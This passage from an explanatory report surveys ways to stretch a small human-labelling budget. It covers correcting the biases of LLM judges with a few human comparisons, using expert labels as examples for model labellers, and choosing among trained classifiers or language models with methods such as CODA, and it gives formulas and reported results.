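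Newer methods try to estimate the judges' biases directly. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) chooses human labels and judgements from 17 models together, so that the human labels also help separate real preferences from the judges' biases. Tests on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 model judgements. The method did better than a selection rule that ignores the biases at all 15 combinations of budgets, though its advantage was smaller when there were more model judgements. A new project would need more human labels than this, because the experiment also used 8,575 earlier human comparisons to learn its representation and another 128 to get started.

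*DIAL* (2026) also uses a small number of human comparisons, as few as 60 in some tests, to correct a consensus of up to 21 model judges. The human comparisons alone were often too few to give a usable ranking. For example, a model that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score under the Bradley-Terry formula. A version that stayed close to the consensus did well when model judgements were plentiful, but when they were scarce, it was better to let the human labels change the consensus more.

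Human labels can also serve as examples for models that label data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which produced one of the reward models Oh and colleagues used in their experiments, gave its model labellers nearly the same instructions as its human ones, along with up to eight comparisons retrieved from a trusted set. Each expert label can then influence many model labels, so careful labelling becomes more valuable, but any mistake also spreads.

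### Choosing among trained models

Active selection has its best recent results on a different problem, finding the best of several existing models. Suppose two classifiers agree on 95% of cases. A label on one of those cases shows that both are right or both are wrong, so it can't help a team choose between them. Only about one random label in 20 is useful, and the team can avoid wasting the rest by labeling only the disagreements. The team also doesn't have to retrain a model on the selected examples, so its selection can't produce poor training data.

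Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, apply this idea to many classifiers at once. Their method, CODA, first takes the combined prediction of all the models as a provisional answer for each example. From this it estimates how often each model confuses one class with another, and the probability that each model is the best. It then requests the label expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model most:

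$$\text{gain}(x) = H(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, H\big(P_{\text{best}}^{c}\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $P_{\text{best}}$ gives the current probability that each model is best, and $P_{\text{best}}^{c}$ gives those probabilities if the label were $c$. After each label, CODA updates its estimates and chooses the next example.

CODA had the best results on 18 of 26 tasks. On more than half of them, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. A team with a 2,000-label budget could therefore move 100 labels from the search to choosing between its final candidates. Those labels should be separate from the evaluation sample, because a model chosen for its score on a sample tends to look better on that sample than it really is.

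However, one of CODA's worst failures was on CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task in which most comments are harmless. Over the first 100 labels, the model it chose was on average 3.2 points less accurate than the best one, compared with 1.4 points for random sampling and 0.1 for uncertainty sampling. CODA's starting estimate of the classes was more balanced than the data. The most accurate model also heavily favored the larger class, with 98% accuracy on harmless comments and 54% on toxic ones. A safety team might not want that model, so it should decide how to weigh missed harm against false alarms before it compares candidates.

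For models that write text, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, choose the prompts on which the likeliest candidates give the least similar responses. If $P_j$ is the current probability that model $j$ is best and $s$ measures the similarity of two responses, the method picks the prompt $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} P_j\, P_k\; s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big)$$

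where $f_j(q)$ is model $j$'s response. A person then supplies the correct answer, and models with responses close to it become more probable.

Across 23 datasets and 156 models, this method always needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The largest saving was 81.8%, a label efficiency of about 5.5. However, the candidates must already be quite different, and the similarity measure has to capture the differences that matter. Two responses can share nearly all their words even when one is safe and the other leaves out a crucial warning. Each label is also a full reference answer, and writing one takes an expert longer than choosing between two responses.
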